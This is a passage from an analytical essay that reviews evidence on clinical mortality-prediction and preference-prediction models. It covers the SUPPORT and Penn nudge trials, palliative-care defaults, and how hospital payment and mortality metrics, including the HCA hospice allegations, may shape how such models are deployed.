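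Their paper is about a policy for allocating scarce organs, but the distinction between means and ends also helps with one person's treatment. "Would you want CPR?" is a question about means, and answering it well requires knowing how often CPR works and what state it leaves people in. "Would you want to live if you could no longer recognize your family?" is about an end. The 1% rule that matched surrogates in 2007 was based mostly on ends, while the Swiss models predict a choice of means.

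Knowing a patient's goals is not always enough to choose a treatment. Some Jehovah's Witnesses refuse blood transfusions whatever the result, because the treatment itself matters to them. Choosing a treatment to meet a goal also requires estimating how likely each option is to achieve it. Those estimates require a forecast of survival and recovery, so a system meant to replace a mortality model might still need one.

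Anagnostides and colleagues also warn that people distort their answers when they stand to gain from it. Small rural transplant centers, for instance, benefit from rules that share organs over longer distances. Patients have little reason to lie about their own wishes, but a relative or hospital that supplies information about a patient may have reason to.

### Who consults the predictor

Even a model that predicted patients' preferences well would leave the institution with a lot of power. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides substituted judgment into working out what the patient would have chosen and the moral claim that others should act on that choice. A predictor helps only with the first part.

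Suppose a model predicts a 70% chance that an unconscious patient would refuse a ventilator. If letting someone die who wanted to live is nine times as bad as keeping someone alive who didn't, then under the threshold formula, doctors should withdraw the ventilator only when that chance is above 90%. A hospital that considers the two mistakes equally bad would withdraw it at anything above 50%. With 100 patients like this one, that hospital would follow the wishes of 70 and let 30 die who wanted treatment. Howard and colleagues suggest making the prediction a "soft" default, which doctors would follow unless the surrogate objects. That would spare some families a terrible decision but make the hospital's threshold matter more.

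Even if every prediction were correct, the hospital could also influence care by choosing when to consult the model. Imagine 100 families who want treatment to continue and 100 who want it to stop, with 30 in each group wrong about what the patient wants. A hospital that consults the model only when families want to continue would correct 30 mistakes, all by stopping treatment, and would miss the 30 patients in the other group who wanted to live. A hospital with a shared-savings contract would have a financial reason to use the model this way, while one paid by fee-for-service would have a reason to consult it only when families want to stop. Five of the 26 surrogates in Howard and colleagues' study worried that hospitals might use such a model to deny expensive care.

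Most patients whom a mortality model flags in a clinic can still speak, so clinicians can ask them what they want instead of predicting it. A predictor might still help by estimating who would welcome the conversation and who would rather not hear a forecast. It could also fill in a draft advance directive for the patient to correct, an idea that Earp and colleagues credit to two of their commentators. A tired patient might sign the draft without changing it, so the hospital would need to check that patients do correct it.

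A hospital could consult the predictor for every patient who can't speak, whatever the family has asked for. Howard and colleagues suggest that an independent board oversee how a predictor is developed and used. The board could also set the threshold and ask patients in advance how certain they would want a prediction to be before anyone acted on it.

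## Whether clinician nudges changed care through patients' own wishes

Preference predictors are still prototypes, so the best evidence on what happens after a model flags a patient comes from trials of prompts to clinicians. The Penn designers expected prompted clinicians to talk with patients about what they wanted and then adjust treatment to match. But a trial can show that prompts changed treatment without showing that patients' wishes influenced the change.

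### An early trial of forecasts

Researchers tried giving doctors forecasts long before hospitals used machine learning. *A controlled trial to improve care for seriously ill hospitalized patients* (Connors, Dawson and colleagues, 1995) reported the results of SUPPORT, a study at five US teaching hospitals that began by observing 4,301 patients with life-threatening illnesses. Only 47% of doctors knew when their patients wanted to avoid CPR, and 46% of do-not-resuscitate orders came within two days of death. *The SUPPORT Prognostic Model* (Knaus, Harrell and colleagues, 1995) described a model developed from this group that estimated survival over 180 days, the same period Penn's model covers.

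The trial involved another 4,804 patients. Doctors in the intervention group received each patient's estimated chance of being alive on each day of the next six months, along with predictions of CPR outcomes and of disability at two months. A trained nurse also talked with patients, families and staff to find out what patients wanted and to help doctors discuss it. SUPPORT therefore tested slightly more than information alone, but nothing happened automatically if a doctor ignored the forecast or the nurse.

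The intervention changed almost nothing. In the intervention group, 40% of patients discussed their CPR preferences with a doctor, compared with 37% in the control group. Patients in both groups spent about the same time in intensive care, on a ventilator or in a coma before death, and used about the same amount of hospital resources. The strongest sign of improvement was in doctors' knowledge of which patients wanted to avoid CPR, but that difference could have been due to chance. Connors and colleagues concluded that "more proactive and forceful measures may be needed".

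In *Ineffectiveness of the SUPPORT Intervention*, Lynn, DeVries and colleagues (2000) sorted other researchers' explanations for the failure into 11 kinds. Some critics thought doctors could too easily ignore the nurses, or that the approach was too polite. Lynn and colleagues examined ten of the 11 and found none adequate. The eleventh was that improving individual patients' decisions is the wrong way to improve hospital care. If that is right, the Penn designers have the same problem, because they also rely on individual decisions.

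### The Penn trial

Penn's reminders were more forceful than SUPPORT's forecasts. The model behind them uses 559 items from the electronic health record and scores patients every Thursday, according to *Trajectories of mortality risk among patients with cancer and associated end-of-life utilization*. It has an 89% chance of assigning a higher risk to a patient who dies within six months than to one who survives.

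*Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations* (Manz, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports results for 20,506 patients over 40 weeks, from June 2019 to April 2020. The nine cancer clinics formed eight groups, which all began with usual care. After four weeks, two randomly chosen groups started getting the reminders, and two more joined every four weeks until all the clinics had them by week 17. This "stepped-wedge" design lets researchers compare a clinic's results after it starts getting the reminders with its own earlier results and with those of clinics still waiting.

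In their earlier report on the first 16 weeks, Manz and colleagues write that clinicians in every clinic had been getting emails comparing them with their peers for about a year before the trial added patient lists and text messages, so the emails alone probably don't explain the changes that followed. But no clinic got lists of patients chosen without the model, so the trial can't separate the effect of the predictions from the effect of being reminded.

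Patients counted as high-risk if the model predicted at least a 10% chance of dying within six months. Neither of the trial's two main papers gives a reason for choosing 10%, and Penn's pilot had used 30%. A lower threshold flags more of the patients who will die. By the end of follow-up, 35.2% of high-risk patients had died, compared with 3.4% of the others. Even so, 44% of the 1,417 deaths were among patients below the threshold. The median predicted risk among flagged patients was about 35%, well above the threshold.

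Penn's review board waived informed consent because the trial evaluated a health-system initiative that posed minimal risk. This let the researchers study nearly everyone instead of only those willing to sign up. The board's judgement is easy to accept if a flag leads only to a conversation, but less so if it leads some clinicians to give less treatment without having one.

Clinicians recorded conversations in 13.5% of visits with high-risk patients after the reminders began, up from 3.4% before. The rate also rose among patients whom the model had not flagged, from 0.9% to 3.0%. Among patients who died, the share with a recorded conversation rose from 19.5% to 31.4%. Their care changed much less:

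| Patients who died | Usual care | Reminders |
|---|---|---|
| Chemotherapy or immunotherapy in the last 14 days | 10.4% (24 of 231) | 7.5% (72 of 957) |
| Intensive care in the last 30 days | 16.9% | 15.7% |
| Died in the hospital | 11.7% | 11.9% |
| Entered hospice | 59.6% | 60.6% |
| Average days in hospice | 23.9 | 25.5 |

Only the fall in late cancer treatment was statistically significant, and its size depends heavily on how one calculates it.

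### How large was the fall in late treatment?

Under usual care, 24 patients got late treatment and 207 didn't, a rate of 10.4%. With reminders, 72 got it and 885 didn't, a rate of 7.5%. The raw odds ratio is about 0.70. After adjusting for differences between clinics and between periods of the trial, Manz and colleagues report an odds ratio of 0.25 (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.57). Applied to the usual-care rate, that ratio would give a rate of about 2.8% with reminders, well below the 7.5% observed.

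An adjusted effect can be much larger than a raw one when the two groups contain different mixes of patients. In this invented example, doctors at clinic B give more late treatment than those at clinic A, and most patients with reminders come from clinic B.

| | Usual care | Reminders |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 9 of 90 (10%) | 1 of 20 (5%) |
| Clinic B | 3 of 10 (30%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| Both | 12 of 100 (12%) | 9 of 100 (9%) |

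Late treatment halves in clinic A and falls by two thirds in clinic B, but the combined rate falls by only a quarter.

Something similar may have happened at Penn, where clinics started using reminders at different times. In the first 16 weeks, the gastrointestinal clinic accounted for 5% of visits under usual care and 20% of visits with reminders, while the myeloma clinic accounted for 21% and 5%. The adjustment didn't only make the reminders look better, since it lowered the odds ratio for conversations with high-risk patients from 4.5 to 2.6. But the main results don't report late treatment by clinic, so readers can't check how much of the gap comes from the mix of patients.

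The adjusted figure also depends on very few people. Only 24 control patients got late treatment, an average of three per group of clinics. At the 7.5% rate, about 17 would have got it, so the raw difference amounts to about seven patients. A simple calculation that ignores differences between clinics gives a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 7.1 percentage points to a rise of 1.4. No clinic was still giving usual care after week 16, so later patients could not be compared with control patients from the same weeks.

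It isn't clear which patients the reminders affected. Among high-risk patients who died, late treatment fell only from 8.3% to 7.2%, a difference equivalent to about two patients in the control group. Most of the unadjusted fall was among patients the model hadn't classed as high-risk. But adjustment nearly removed the effect in those patients (an odds ratio of 0.84) and increased it in the high-risk patients (0.37, with an interval that just includes no effect). The reminders probably reduced late treatment somewhat, but 0.25 is a fragile estimate of how much.

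### Savings with and without a conversation

*Spending Analysis of Machine Learning-Based Communication Nudges in Oncology* (Patel, Heintz and colleagues, 2024) compared spending in the last six months of life for 1,187 patients from the trial who had died by December 2020. After adjustment, spending was $75.33 a day lower for patients in the reminder group (confidence interval $14.23 to $136.42). That comes to $13,747 per patient who died, or about $13 million for the whole group. Chemotherapy and other systemic therapy accounted for $44.59 of the daily difference, and most of the rest came from office visits and other treatments, such as radiation.

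Patel, Heintz and colleagues describe all 1,187 patients as high-risk. But that number nearly matches the 1,188 patients of all risk levels in the trial's data on late treatment, of whom only 877 were high-risk. The savings analysis therefore probably includes many patients the model had not flagged.

In an earlier conference abstract, *End-of-life spending analysis of randomized trial of machine learning nudges*, Parikh, Chen and colleagues report unadjusted daily figures. Chemotherapy came to $113 with reminders and $164 without, while hospital and emergency care came to $202 with reminders and $200 without. Parikh and colleagues define these figures as reimbursements, whereas the 2024 paper defines them as costs. Lower costs help a hospital's budget, but lower reimbursements may reduce its income, depending on how insurers pay.

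Ravi Parikh told Penn LDI, the university's health economics institute, that the savings were larger than expected from the fall in late chemotherapy, and that they appeared in the reminder group whether or not a serious illness conversation had occurred. This casts some doubt on the idea that the reminders worked by getting clinicians to ask patients what they wanted.

A rough calculation also suggests that recorded conversations can't explain the whole saving. The share of dying patients with a recorded conversation rose by about 12 percentage points. To produce the entire saving, each extra conversation would have had to save $75.33 / 0.12, or about $630 a day. But total spending on control patients was about $450 a day, so even ending all spending would not have saved that much. Using the adjusted odds ratio for conversations lowers the figure to about $430 a day, which is still nearly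 all of that spending. Recorded conversations could more easily explain a saving near the bottom of the confidence interval. If the saving were $14 a day, each extra conversation would have had to save about $120 a day.

Among patients who had a conversation, average daily spending was $37.92 lower after their first conversation than before it. That may understate the effect, because spending rises as death approaches. 2 Minute Medicine's *Machine learning algorithm demonstrates ability to appropriately identify cancer patients* reports that control patients averaged $947 a day in their last month, about twice their six-month average. The difference may instead overstate the effect if patients who agree to talk were already ready to stop treatment, since their spending would have fallen anyway.

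### What else could have reduced treatment

Parikh suggests that the reminders improved decisions even when nobody recorded a conversation. A doctor might ask a patient how they feel about continuing treatment and never fill in the template, in which case the patient's wishes could still have guided the change.

The 16-week data allow a partial check on this. Besides the conversation template, Manz and colleagues counted all other notes in the advance care planning section of the record. These appeared in 2.2% of high-risk visits under usual care and 2.3% with reminders, so clinicians were no more likely to leave informal notes there about what patients wanted. They may have had more talks that they recorded elsewhere or not at all, but there is no direct evidence of this.

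Clinicians may also have changed course without asking patients what they wanted. An oncologist who sees a patient's name on a list of people likely to die might decide not to offer another round of chemotherapy. This would explain why cancer treatment fell but hospice use and hospital deaths didn't change. Oncologists order chemotherapy themselves, but where a patient dies depends much more on the patient, the family and the services available at home. If more patients had been getting the care they wanted, we might expect more deaths outside the hospital, since most people say they want to die at home.

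In a vignette experiment, forecasts changed only about 1% of oncologists' recommendations about advance care planning and palliative care. The experiment didn't test whether forecasts make doctors less likely to order chemotherapy, so it doesn't rule that out.

Stopping treatment without asking may still follow the patient's wishes, since a doctor who has treated someone for years may know that they no longer want it. But the decision then depends on the doctor's guess about those wishes, and doctors often guess worse than relatives do. Stopping without asking would also undermine the reason for waiving consent, because the reminders would be changing treatment directly.

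The pandemic may also explain some of the savings, as Parikh acknowledges. The last clinics switched to the reminders in October 2019, and the researchers grouped patients by the date of their last clinic visit, so nearly everyone who died during the pandemic would have been in the reminder group. In the spring of 2020, patients were avoiding clinics and doctors had reason to be cautious with drugs that weaken the immune system. Adjusting for the period can't separate the pandemic's effect from that of the reminders, because by then every clinic had both. But the pandemic would probably have reduced hospital spending too, and that hardly changed. Comparing only patients who died before March 2020 would be a better test, though it would leave fewer patients.

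2 Minute Medicine notes that the two groups also differed significantly at the start, so some of the saving may reflect who the patients were. Still, the overall pattern fits clinicians changing care directly somewhat better than it fits many hidden conversations, though the data are too limited to support a stronger conclusion.

### Other prompts and defaults

Four later studies tested different ways of prompting clinicians. In *Clinician- and Patient-Directed Communication Strategies for Patients With Cancer*, Takvorian, Gabriel and colleagues (2024) studied 4,450 high-risk patients at Penn whose clinicians all already received text reminders. They randomized teams of clinicians to receive weekly comparisons with their peers or not, and separately randomized patients to receive a three-question survey before their visit or not. This "2 × 2" design produced four groups, with one nudge, the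 other, both or neither.

*Advanced Care Planning for Hospitalized Patients Following Clinician Notification of Patient Mortality* (Chi, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tested a more personal prompt in St. Louis. A model estimated hospital patients' risk of dying or entering hospice within 30 days, and a member of the study team messaged the doctors of up to four high-risk patients a day. Instead of randomizing, Chi and colleagues matched 168 of these patients with similar patients at three nearby hospitals, and also compared both sets of hospitals with an earlier period.

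The other two studies tested default palliative care, which goes ahead unless someone cancels it. In *Default palliative care consultation for seriously ill hospitalized patients*, Courtright, Madden and colleagues (2024) randomized the dates on which 11 hospitals began ordering consultations automatically for patients aged 65 or older with advanced lung disease, dementia or kidney failure. The hospitals selected patients by diagnosis and other simple criteria, without a mortality model. Doctors had 24 hours to cancel and did so in about 10% of cases.

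*Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer* (Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that randomized 15 community cancer clinics in Tennessee, with 562 patients. The trial used a score based on national palliative care guidelines. Unless the clinician opted out within 48 hours, a nurse phoned the patient and offered a palliative care visit.

| Study | Primary outcome | Without the new prompt | With it | Other care |
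|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takvorian and colleagues | Recorded conversation within six months | 11.2% | 14.1% with both nudges | No clear change in aggressive care near death |
| Chi and colleagues | Recorded discussion of goals | 16% | 60% | No clear change in hospice use or resuscitation status compared with the earlier period |
| Courtright and colleagues | Length of hospital stay | – | No clear difference | More do-not-resuscitate orders and discharges to hospice |
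| Parikh and colleagues | Completed palliative care visit | 8.3% | 43.9% | Cancer treatment in the last 14 days fell from 16.1% to 6.5% |

Takvorian and colleagues' result challenges the designers' account most directly. Neither nudge alone raised the rate of conversations, and using both raised it by only three percentage points, which was barely statistically significant. Care near the end of life did not change detectably. But only 773 of the patients died, and such a small increase in conversations could hardly have changed the average patient's care much. The trial therefore can't show that conversations have no effect on treatment.

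Of the 1,166 patients who answered the survey, 88% wanted to know "all the details" and 62% said they would go through "everything" to potentially live longer. If clinicians had carried out those wishes as stated, many conversations would have led to more treatment. Patients might change their minds after hearing what "everything" involves and how little it might help, but their answers make it harder to assume that a fall in chemotherapy reflects what they wanted.

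A message from a colleague may be harder to ignore than an automatic text, which could partly explain the large effect in St. Louis. Chi and colleagues also counted free-text notes, so their rates aren't directly comparable with Penn's. Their estimates for later care are too imprecise to support firm conclusions. For example, the odds ratio for entering hospice was 1.80, with a confidence interval from 0.30 to almost 15.

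Default orders made patients much more likely to see a palliative specialist. In Courtright and colleagues' trial, 43.9% of patients had a consultation with the default order and 16.6% without it. By contrast, *A novel referral system to optimize timing to specialized palliative care* describes a tool that oncologists had to fill in at each visit. The referral rate was 20% before the hospital introduced it and 21% after. That was a before-and-after comparison at one center, but it fits the lesson of SUPPORT that giving doctors better information often isn't enough to change care.

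Length of stay was an odd primary outcome if the aim was to give patients what they wanted. Scott Halpern, one of the trial's authors, said on the GeriPal podcast that hospitals' business case for palliative care had depended on shorter stays. He and Courtright have since sworn never to use length of stay as a primary outcome again. Halpern thinks the increase in hospice use without an increase in hospital deaths suggests, but doesn't prove, that care matched patients' goals.

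Halpern also described an analysis of patients who saw a palliative specialist only because of the default order, which found a "pretty big reduction" in the length of their stays. The simplest version of this method divides the order's overall effect by the increase in consultations. It assumes that the order made no difference to patients who did not see a specialist. The $630 a day for Penn comes from the same division, with recorded conversations in place of consultations. That figure is impossible, which suggests that the assumption fails there, unless chance or the pandemic inflated the savings.

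In the Tennessee trial, patients had a clearer say. Clinicians let the referral go ahead for 265 of 296 patients, and 166 of those 265 (63%) agreed to a visit when the nurse phoned. Their choice determined whether they saw a specialist, but it doesn't explain why late cancer treatment fell. Patients may have learned more about their options and decided to stop, or oncologists may have taken the referral as a sign that it was time to stop. Parikh and colleagues suggest that defaults aimed at clinicians have the most effect on decisions that oncologists control, such as ordering chemotherapy. Patients' reported quality of life and sense of being heard did not improve, though many didn't complete the later surveys.

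### From prompt to treatment

Randomized trials give good evidence that prompts lead clinicians to record more conversations, and that defaults lead more patients to see palliative specialists. The evidence that prompts reduce cancer treatment near the end of life is weaker. Two trials found a reduction, but the raw difference was equivalent to only about seven patients in the control group at Penn and eight in Tennessee. Prompts may well reduce such treatment, but nobody has shown that the conversations cause the reduction.

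There is even less evidence that patients' wishes caused the change in care. None of the trials' main results compare the treatment patients received with what they had said they wanted. Chemotherapy could therefore have fallen because clinicians listened to patients who wanted to stop, or because they stopped treatment earlier for patients who wanted to continue, and both could have happened in the same clinic.

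Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by asking patients about their goals before randomizing their clinicians to receive reminders. If reminders work through patients' wishes, late chemotherapy should fall mainly among patients who put comfort first. If it fell just as much among patients willing to undergo every available treatment, clinicians would probably be acting on the forecast rather than on patients' wishes. The researchers would need to ask patients again after the conversation with their clinician, because some will have changed their minds.

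## Whether deployments follow hospitals' costs and quality ratings

If hospitals use mortality models to serve their own finances or ratings, which patients they flag should depend on how they are paid and rated. Medicare usually pays a fixed sum for a hospital stay, based mainly on the diagnosis, so pure fee-for-service describes outpatient chemotherapy better than inpatient care.

| What the hospital's income or rating depends on | Effect when a patient has less treatment or enters hospice | Whom a hospital guided only by this would flag |
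|---|---|---|
| A fee for each service | It loses the fees | Few patients or none |
| A fixed payment for each stay | It keeps the payment and avoids the cost of extra days | Inpatients likely to stay a long time |
| A share of savings | It keeps part of what the payer saves | Patients covered by that contract |
| Deaths inside the hospital | Its death rate falls if the patient leaves before dying | Patients about to die in the building |

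A hospital that wanted only to help patients would look for unmet needs regardless of insurance, preferably months before death. Most hospitals have a mix of contracts, so their deployments rarely match one row exactly.

Profit alone may not explain why Penn kept its reminders running after the first trial. Penn's cancer practices were not all under value-based payment, and most of the savings came from cancer drugs, which bring in income under fee-for-service. But Penn may not have known how the reminders affected its income, because the spending analysis came out years after that trial. The case suggests that a hospital will run such a program without a clear prospect of profit, but it does not show whether a hospital would accept a known loss.

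### Mass General Brigham's pilot

A pilot at Newton-Wellesley Hospital, near Boston, fits the shared-savings prediction. Mass General Brigham ran it for six months starting in 2023. According to Fierce Healthcare, the hospital used Radial's Smart Hospice tool, which searches insurance claims and medical records for patients "on the border" whom clinicians might otherwise miss. Staff who plan discharges checked the tool's list every day and referred suitable patients to the palliative care team on the first or second day of their stay.

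The pilot's results cover 1,522 patients, all in the health system's Medicare shared-savings program. A hospital interested in savings would start with these patients, but it could also choose them because the tool requires claims data, which Medicare gives to organizations in the program for their patients.

Newton-Wellesley referred 3.7% of patients to hospice, slightly below the national median. Before the launch, staff estimated that raising this to 4.2% would add 15 referrals a year and save $411,825, or about $27,000 per referral. An estimate made in advance is better evidence of an intent to save money than savings noticed afterward, though staff may have needed it only to get a budget.

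The tool recommended a consultation for 9% of the 1,522 patients, or about 137. Forty had one, and the hospital estimated that 17 of those would have been missed without the tool. The health system and Radial projected that if 13 of the patients enrolled in hospice, total medical spending would fall by $850,000. That is about $65,000 per enrollment, more than twice the figure from before the launch. Fierce Healthcare does not explain the difference.

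The tool probably accounts for only part of the $850,000, because staff would have found 23 of the 40 patients without it. If 13 of every 40 patients seen by the palliative team enroll, the 17 extra consultations produce between five and six enrollments, or about $360,000 at $65,000 each. The health system would keep only its contractual share of that amount, and would still have to pay for the software and the palliative team's time.

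Its leaders argue that patients benefit too. Amy Baughman, the system's medical director for care continuum, told Fierce Healthcare that patients will get "a lot of aggressive interventions" if nobody does anything different. According to the system's data, more than 10% of its shared-savings patients were dying within 30 days of leaving a skilled nursing facility, which provides nursing and rehabilitation after a hospital stay. Some of them may have spent their last weeks in rehabilitation when they could have been at home. Baughman also stressed that the tool only recommends patients and that several care teams then decide what to do.

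Staff rated 92% of the recommended patients as suitable to screen for palliative care or hospice, although they didn't rate everyone. In surveys before and after the pilot, the share of staff who felt they had the right tools to justify a palliative consultation rose by a quarter.

All these ratings came from staff. The reported results include no measure of whether the 40 patients found the consultation helpful or got the care they asked for. The projected savings of $850,000 also count only patients who enroll in hospice, so a patient who met the palliative team and chose full treatment would add nothing to the total, even if the consultation went perfectly. A hospital that judged the program by that projection would have a financial reason to prefer that patients choose hospice, though nothing in the account of the pilot suggests that staff pushed them toward it.

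### How much spending a model could reach

The financial case for mortality models often starts from the estimate that a quarter of Medicare spending goes to people in their last year of life. In *Predictive modeling of U.S. health care spending in late life*, Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues (2018) tested how much of that spending anyone could have identified beforehand. They trained a model on Medicare claims to predict each person's chance of dying within a year, then added up spending by predicted risk rather than by who had actually died.

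Less than 5% of spending went to people whose predicted risk of dying within the year was above 50%. Most people who die in a given year did not look likely to die at its start, and many of the sickest survive. Spending is concentrated on people who die, but Einav and colleagues found that 30 to 50% of that concentration comes from spending more on the sick, including those who recover.

These results limit what a payer can hope to save by flagging only patients who will probably die. Even if hospitals cut spending by a quarter for everyone with a risk of death above 50%, Medicare would save little more than 1% of its budget. A hospital could target more spending by lowering the threshold, but it would then flag many more patients who are going to live, and they could lose years of life if they were treated less.

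A single hospital can still benefit financially from fifteen referrals at $27,000 each, whatever share of national spending they represent. Hospitals also see people when they are already ill, so their predictions may be more accurate than those made for all Medicare patients at the start of a year. The study mainly undermines the argument that end-of-life spending is obviously wasted and that a good enough model could remove it.

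### How hospice changes a hospital's death rate

Moving patients to hospice can improve a hospital's ratings even when it saves the hospital no money. Suppose a risk model expects 100 deaths among a hospital's patients and 85 die there. The in-hospital mortality index is then 0.85. If 15 of the 85 patients who died had moved to hospice the day before, the index would have been 0.70, even though the same people would have died at about the same time.

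The Hospitalist, a magazine for doctors who treat inpatients, gives the example of an 86-year-old woman who comes in for gallbladder surgery, develops pneumonia and gets worse in intensive care. After a conversation about the goals of her care, her family enrolls her in hospice, and she dies the next day. One common definition of hospital mortality doesn't count her death because she was under hospice care. If her family had refused hospice, the hospital would have had one more death on its record for the same patient and treatment.

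The article acknowledges that this definition could create pressure to enroll patients who are about to die, and suggests also measuring the time from hospice enrollment to death. If a hospital's index improved while more of its hospice patients died within hours of enrolling, the enrollments would probably have improved the index more than they helped the patients.

Medicare's published death rates are harder to change in this way, because they count deaths within 30 days of admission wherever they happen. A patient who moves to hospice on the fifth day and dies on the sixth still counts. Lah, Wilson and colleagues (2018) explain in *Association of hospice utilization and publicly reported outcomes following hospitalization for pneumonia* that Medicare officials worried about giving hospitals a reason to enroll high-risk patients in hospice early, so they decided to exclude only patients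 who were in hospice before admission or enrolled on the first day.

Lah and colleagues compared 2,196 hospitals using 2012 data to see whether hospice use still affected the published figures. They measured hospice use as the average number of days a hospital's patients spent in hospice during their last six months of life. They adjusted for the hospitals' quality scores, local income, region and supply of beds.

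Hospitals whose patients used more hospice had lower published death rates for pneumonia, but the difference was small. A hospital at the 25th percentile of hospice use averaged 15.2 hospice days, and one at the 75th averaged 24.6. The typical death rate was 12%, and multiplying the gap in hospice days by the average of the study's three estimates lowers that rate by about 0.2 percentage points. The researchers calculated that the change would move a hospital at most 5 percentile points in the rankings. They suspect the true effect is larger, because their hospice figures covered patients with many chronic illnesses and not just pneumonia.

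Heart failure did not show this pattern. Among hospitals with low death rates for heart failure, those that used hospice more tended to have slightly higher mortality. If hospitals could easily use hospice to improve their published rates, the effect would probably appear for both diseases.

The pneumonia result could have arisen without hospitals gaming the measure. Medicare uses billing codes to adjust for how sick patients are, and the codes may miss how close some patients are to death. If a town has many people in hospice, removing them from its hospital's figures, as the rule does, leaves patients who are healthier than the codes indicate. Lah and colleagues doubt that gaming caused their main results, but they warn that the measure could encourage hospice use regardless of what patients want, especially as some of Medicare's payments depend on the measure.

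Readmission rates give hospitals another incentive to use hospice. Medicare includes hospice patients in these rates, and people who have chosen to die at home are seldom readmitted. In the same study, hospitals with more hospice use had lower readmission rates for pneumonia.

The choice of mortality measure can change how hospitals compare on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *In-Hospital vs 30-Day Sepsis Mortality at US Safety-Net and Non–Safety-Net Hospitals*, Law, Bosch and colleagues (2024) compared Medicare patients with sepsis at safety-net hospitals, which treat many poor patients, with those at other hospitals. Patients at safety-net hospitals were more likely to die in the hospital but about as likely to die within 30 days. Safety-net hospitals sent fewer patients to hospice, so more of their patients' deaths happened in the hospital.

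A measure of in-hospital deaths can make a hospital look worse because its patients don't go to hospice. Some may have had no hospice service nearby or no home suitable for it. Others may have wanted to continue treatment, as patients who mistrust hospitals often do. A safety-net hospital could improve its mortality index by persuading those patients to leave for hospice, even if it already treated sepsis as well as any other hospital.

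### The allegations against HCA

In June 2023 NBC News reported on interviews with six nurses and 27 doctors who worked or had worked at 16 HCA Healthcare hospitals in seven states. HCA is the largest hospital company in the United States. All of them said their hospitals pushed palliative and end-of-life care to improve performance figures, including in-hospital deaths, readmissions and length of stay, according to the summary in KFF Health News' *Doctors Allege HCA Hospitals Push Hospice Care To Lift Mortality Stats* (2023).

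Staff also described an algorithm called the "vulnerability index". Becker's Hospital Review's *Clinicians claim HCA hospitals push patients into end-of-life care to boost metrics* reports that two HCA hospitals used it to identify the patients most likely to die soon, who then became candidates for palliative care. One internal document recommended considering palliative care for "patients with prolonged length of stay". An analysis from one hospital showed that almost a third of palliative consultations led to inpatient hospice or a planned discharge to hospice.

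HCA denied the claims. Its spokesperson, Ed Fishbough, told Becker's Hospital Review it was "not true" that anything other than a physician's independent judgment determined care. Fishbough said NBC had refused to help HCA get patients' permission to discuss their cases, and that the patients' medical records would show when a doctor had recommended hospice. HCA would not comment to NBC on the algorithm.

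On the same day SEIU, a large union of healthcare workers, published its own analysis of Medicare claims. Healthcare Dive (2023) summarizes the union's main findings:

- The rate at which HCA hospitals transferred patients to hospice rose by more than 50% between 2017 and 2021, when it was nearly 40% above the national average.
- The share of those patients who died on the day of their transfer rose from 7% to 18%, more than double the national average.
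- HCA's in-hospital death rate stayed below the national average.

Deaths on the day of transfer are the most informative, because they are close to the check The Hospitalist suggests. If a hospital had made 100 transfers in 2017, seven of those patients would have died the same day. With 50% more transfers in 2021, 27 of 150 would have. Same-day deaths would account for 20 of the 50 additional transfers. These patients had almost no time to benefit from hospice, but their deaths no longer counted against the hospital.

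The pattern fits what critics would expect from a hospital trying to lower its index, but other explanations are possible. The comparison with the national average doesn't account for differences in patients or local hospice services. The period also included the pandemic, which killed many people quickly. Families may value even a few hours of hospice. NHPCO's *Debunking Hospice Myths Propagated by Recent News Story* (2023), a statement from the hospice trade association, criticized NBC's report for discouraging conversations about death and said that a hospice stay of any length helps patients and relatives.

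But NHPCO also said that its members had complained of hospitals pressuring them to admit patients in the last hours of life. It had asked Medicare to publish clear guidance on the hospital mortality measure. NHPCO took no position on HCA specifically, but its complaint suggests that the problem extends beyond one company. The complaint also comes from organizations that generally gain from more referrals.

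Both main sources of the allegations have limits. The 33 people who spoke to NBC about their employer were not a random sample, and they came from fewer than a tenth of HCA's 184 hospitals. SEIU, the other source, has fought HCA over staffing for years. Its report relied partly on a 2018 lawsuit in which a former HCA surgery chief alleged pressure to move unprofitable patients to hospice. The plaintiff dropped the case after the government decided not to join it.

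SEIU pointed to executives' bonuses as a motive. According to HCA Healthcare's *Definitive Proxy Statement* (2026), a filing for shareholders, earnings determine 80% of the target annual bonus and quality measures determine 20%. The mortality index makes up 15% of the quality part, or 3% of the target bonus. In 2025, an index of 0.85 earned the full amount for that measure, and 0.70 or lower earned double.

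HCA's index was 0.613, so executives got double. For Samuel Hazen, the chief executive, that was about $166,000 of an annual bonus of $5.4 million. The index could have been about 14% higher without reducing any executive's 2025 bonus, so a few more or fewer hospice transfers would have made no difference. This weakens the claim that executives' bonuses explain what hospitals did, at least for that year. But the index may have been closer to the cut-offs when the alleged pressure took place, and managers of individual hospitals may have had their own targets. Quality payments from Medicare and private insurers can also affect the earnings that determine most of the bonus.

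An index of 0.613 means that about 39% fewer patients died than the risk model predicted. A hospital can get this result by providing better care, by recording patients' illnesses more fully, which raises the number of predicted deaths, or by discharging more patients before they die. The index doesn't show how much each contributed.

No court or regulator appears to have ruled on the allegations. Complications and mortality still make up 30% of the quality part of HCA's 2026 executive bonus plan, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HCA details 2026 exec bonus plan; longtime board member to retire* (2026). A 2026 shareholder resolution, listed in a database run by PRI, an investors' network, repeats the claim about early hospice but adds no evidence for it.

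The claims about the algorithm are the least developed of the allegations against HCA. Nobody has published its threshold, what staff had to do about a high score or whether a score changed any patient's care. Even a full description might not resolve the allegations, because a description of Stanford's program, which also grew out of concern about hospital deaths, would be similar. The serious allegation is that staff pressed families who had not wanted hospice to accept it, and evidence for that would have to come from the families and the medical records.

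### UnitedHealth's prediction of length of stay

The best-known lawsuit over a prediction tool in US healthcare concerns nH Predict, which is owned by the insurer UnitedHealth. The tool estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving the hospital, often in a nursing home, rather than the patient's risk of death. It compares the patient with six million others in a database and produces a target discharge date. Casey Ross and Bob Herman investigated it for the news outlet STAT, in articles reprinted in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist*.

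UnitedHealth sells Medicare Advantage plans, private alternatives to traditional Medicare. The plans have a financial interest in shorter nursing home stays, while the homes have long profited by keeping patients as long as possible. NaviHealth, the company behind the tool, offered to manage patients' care for 60 to 90 days after a hospital stay and share any savings with the insurer.

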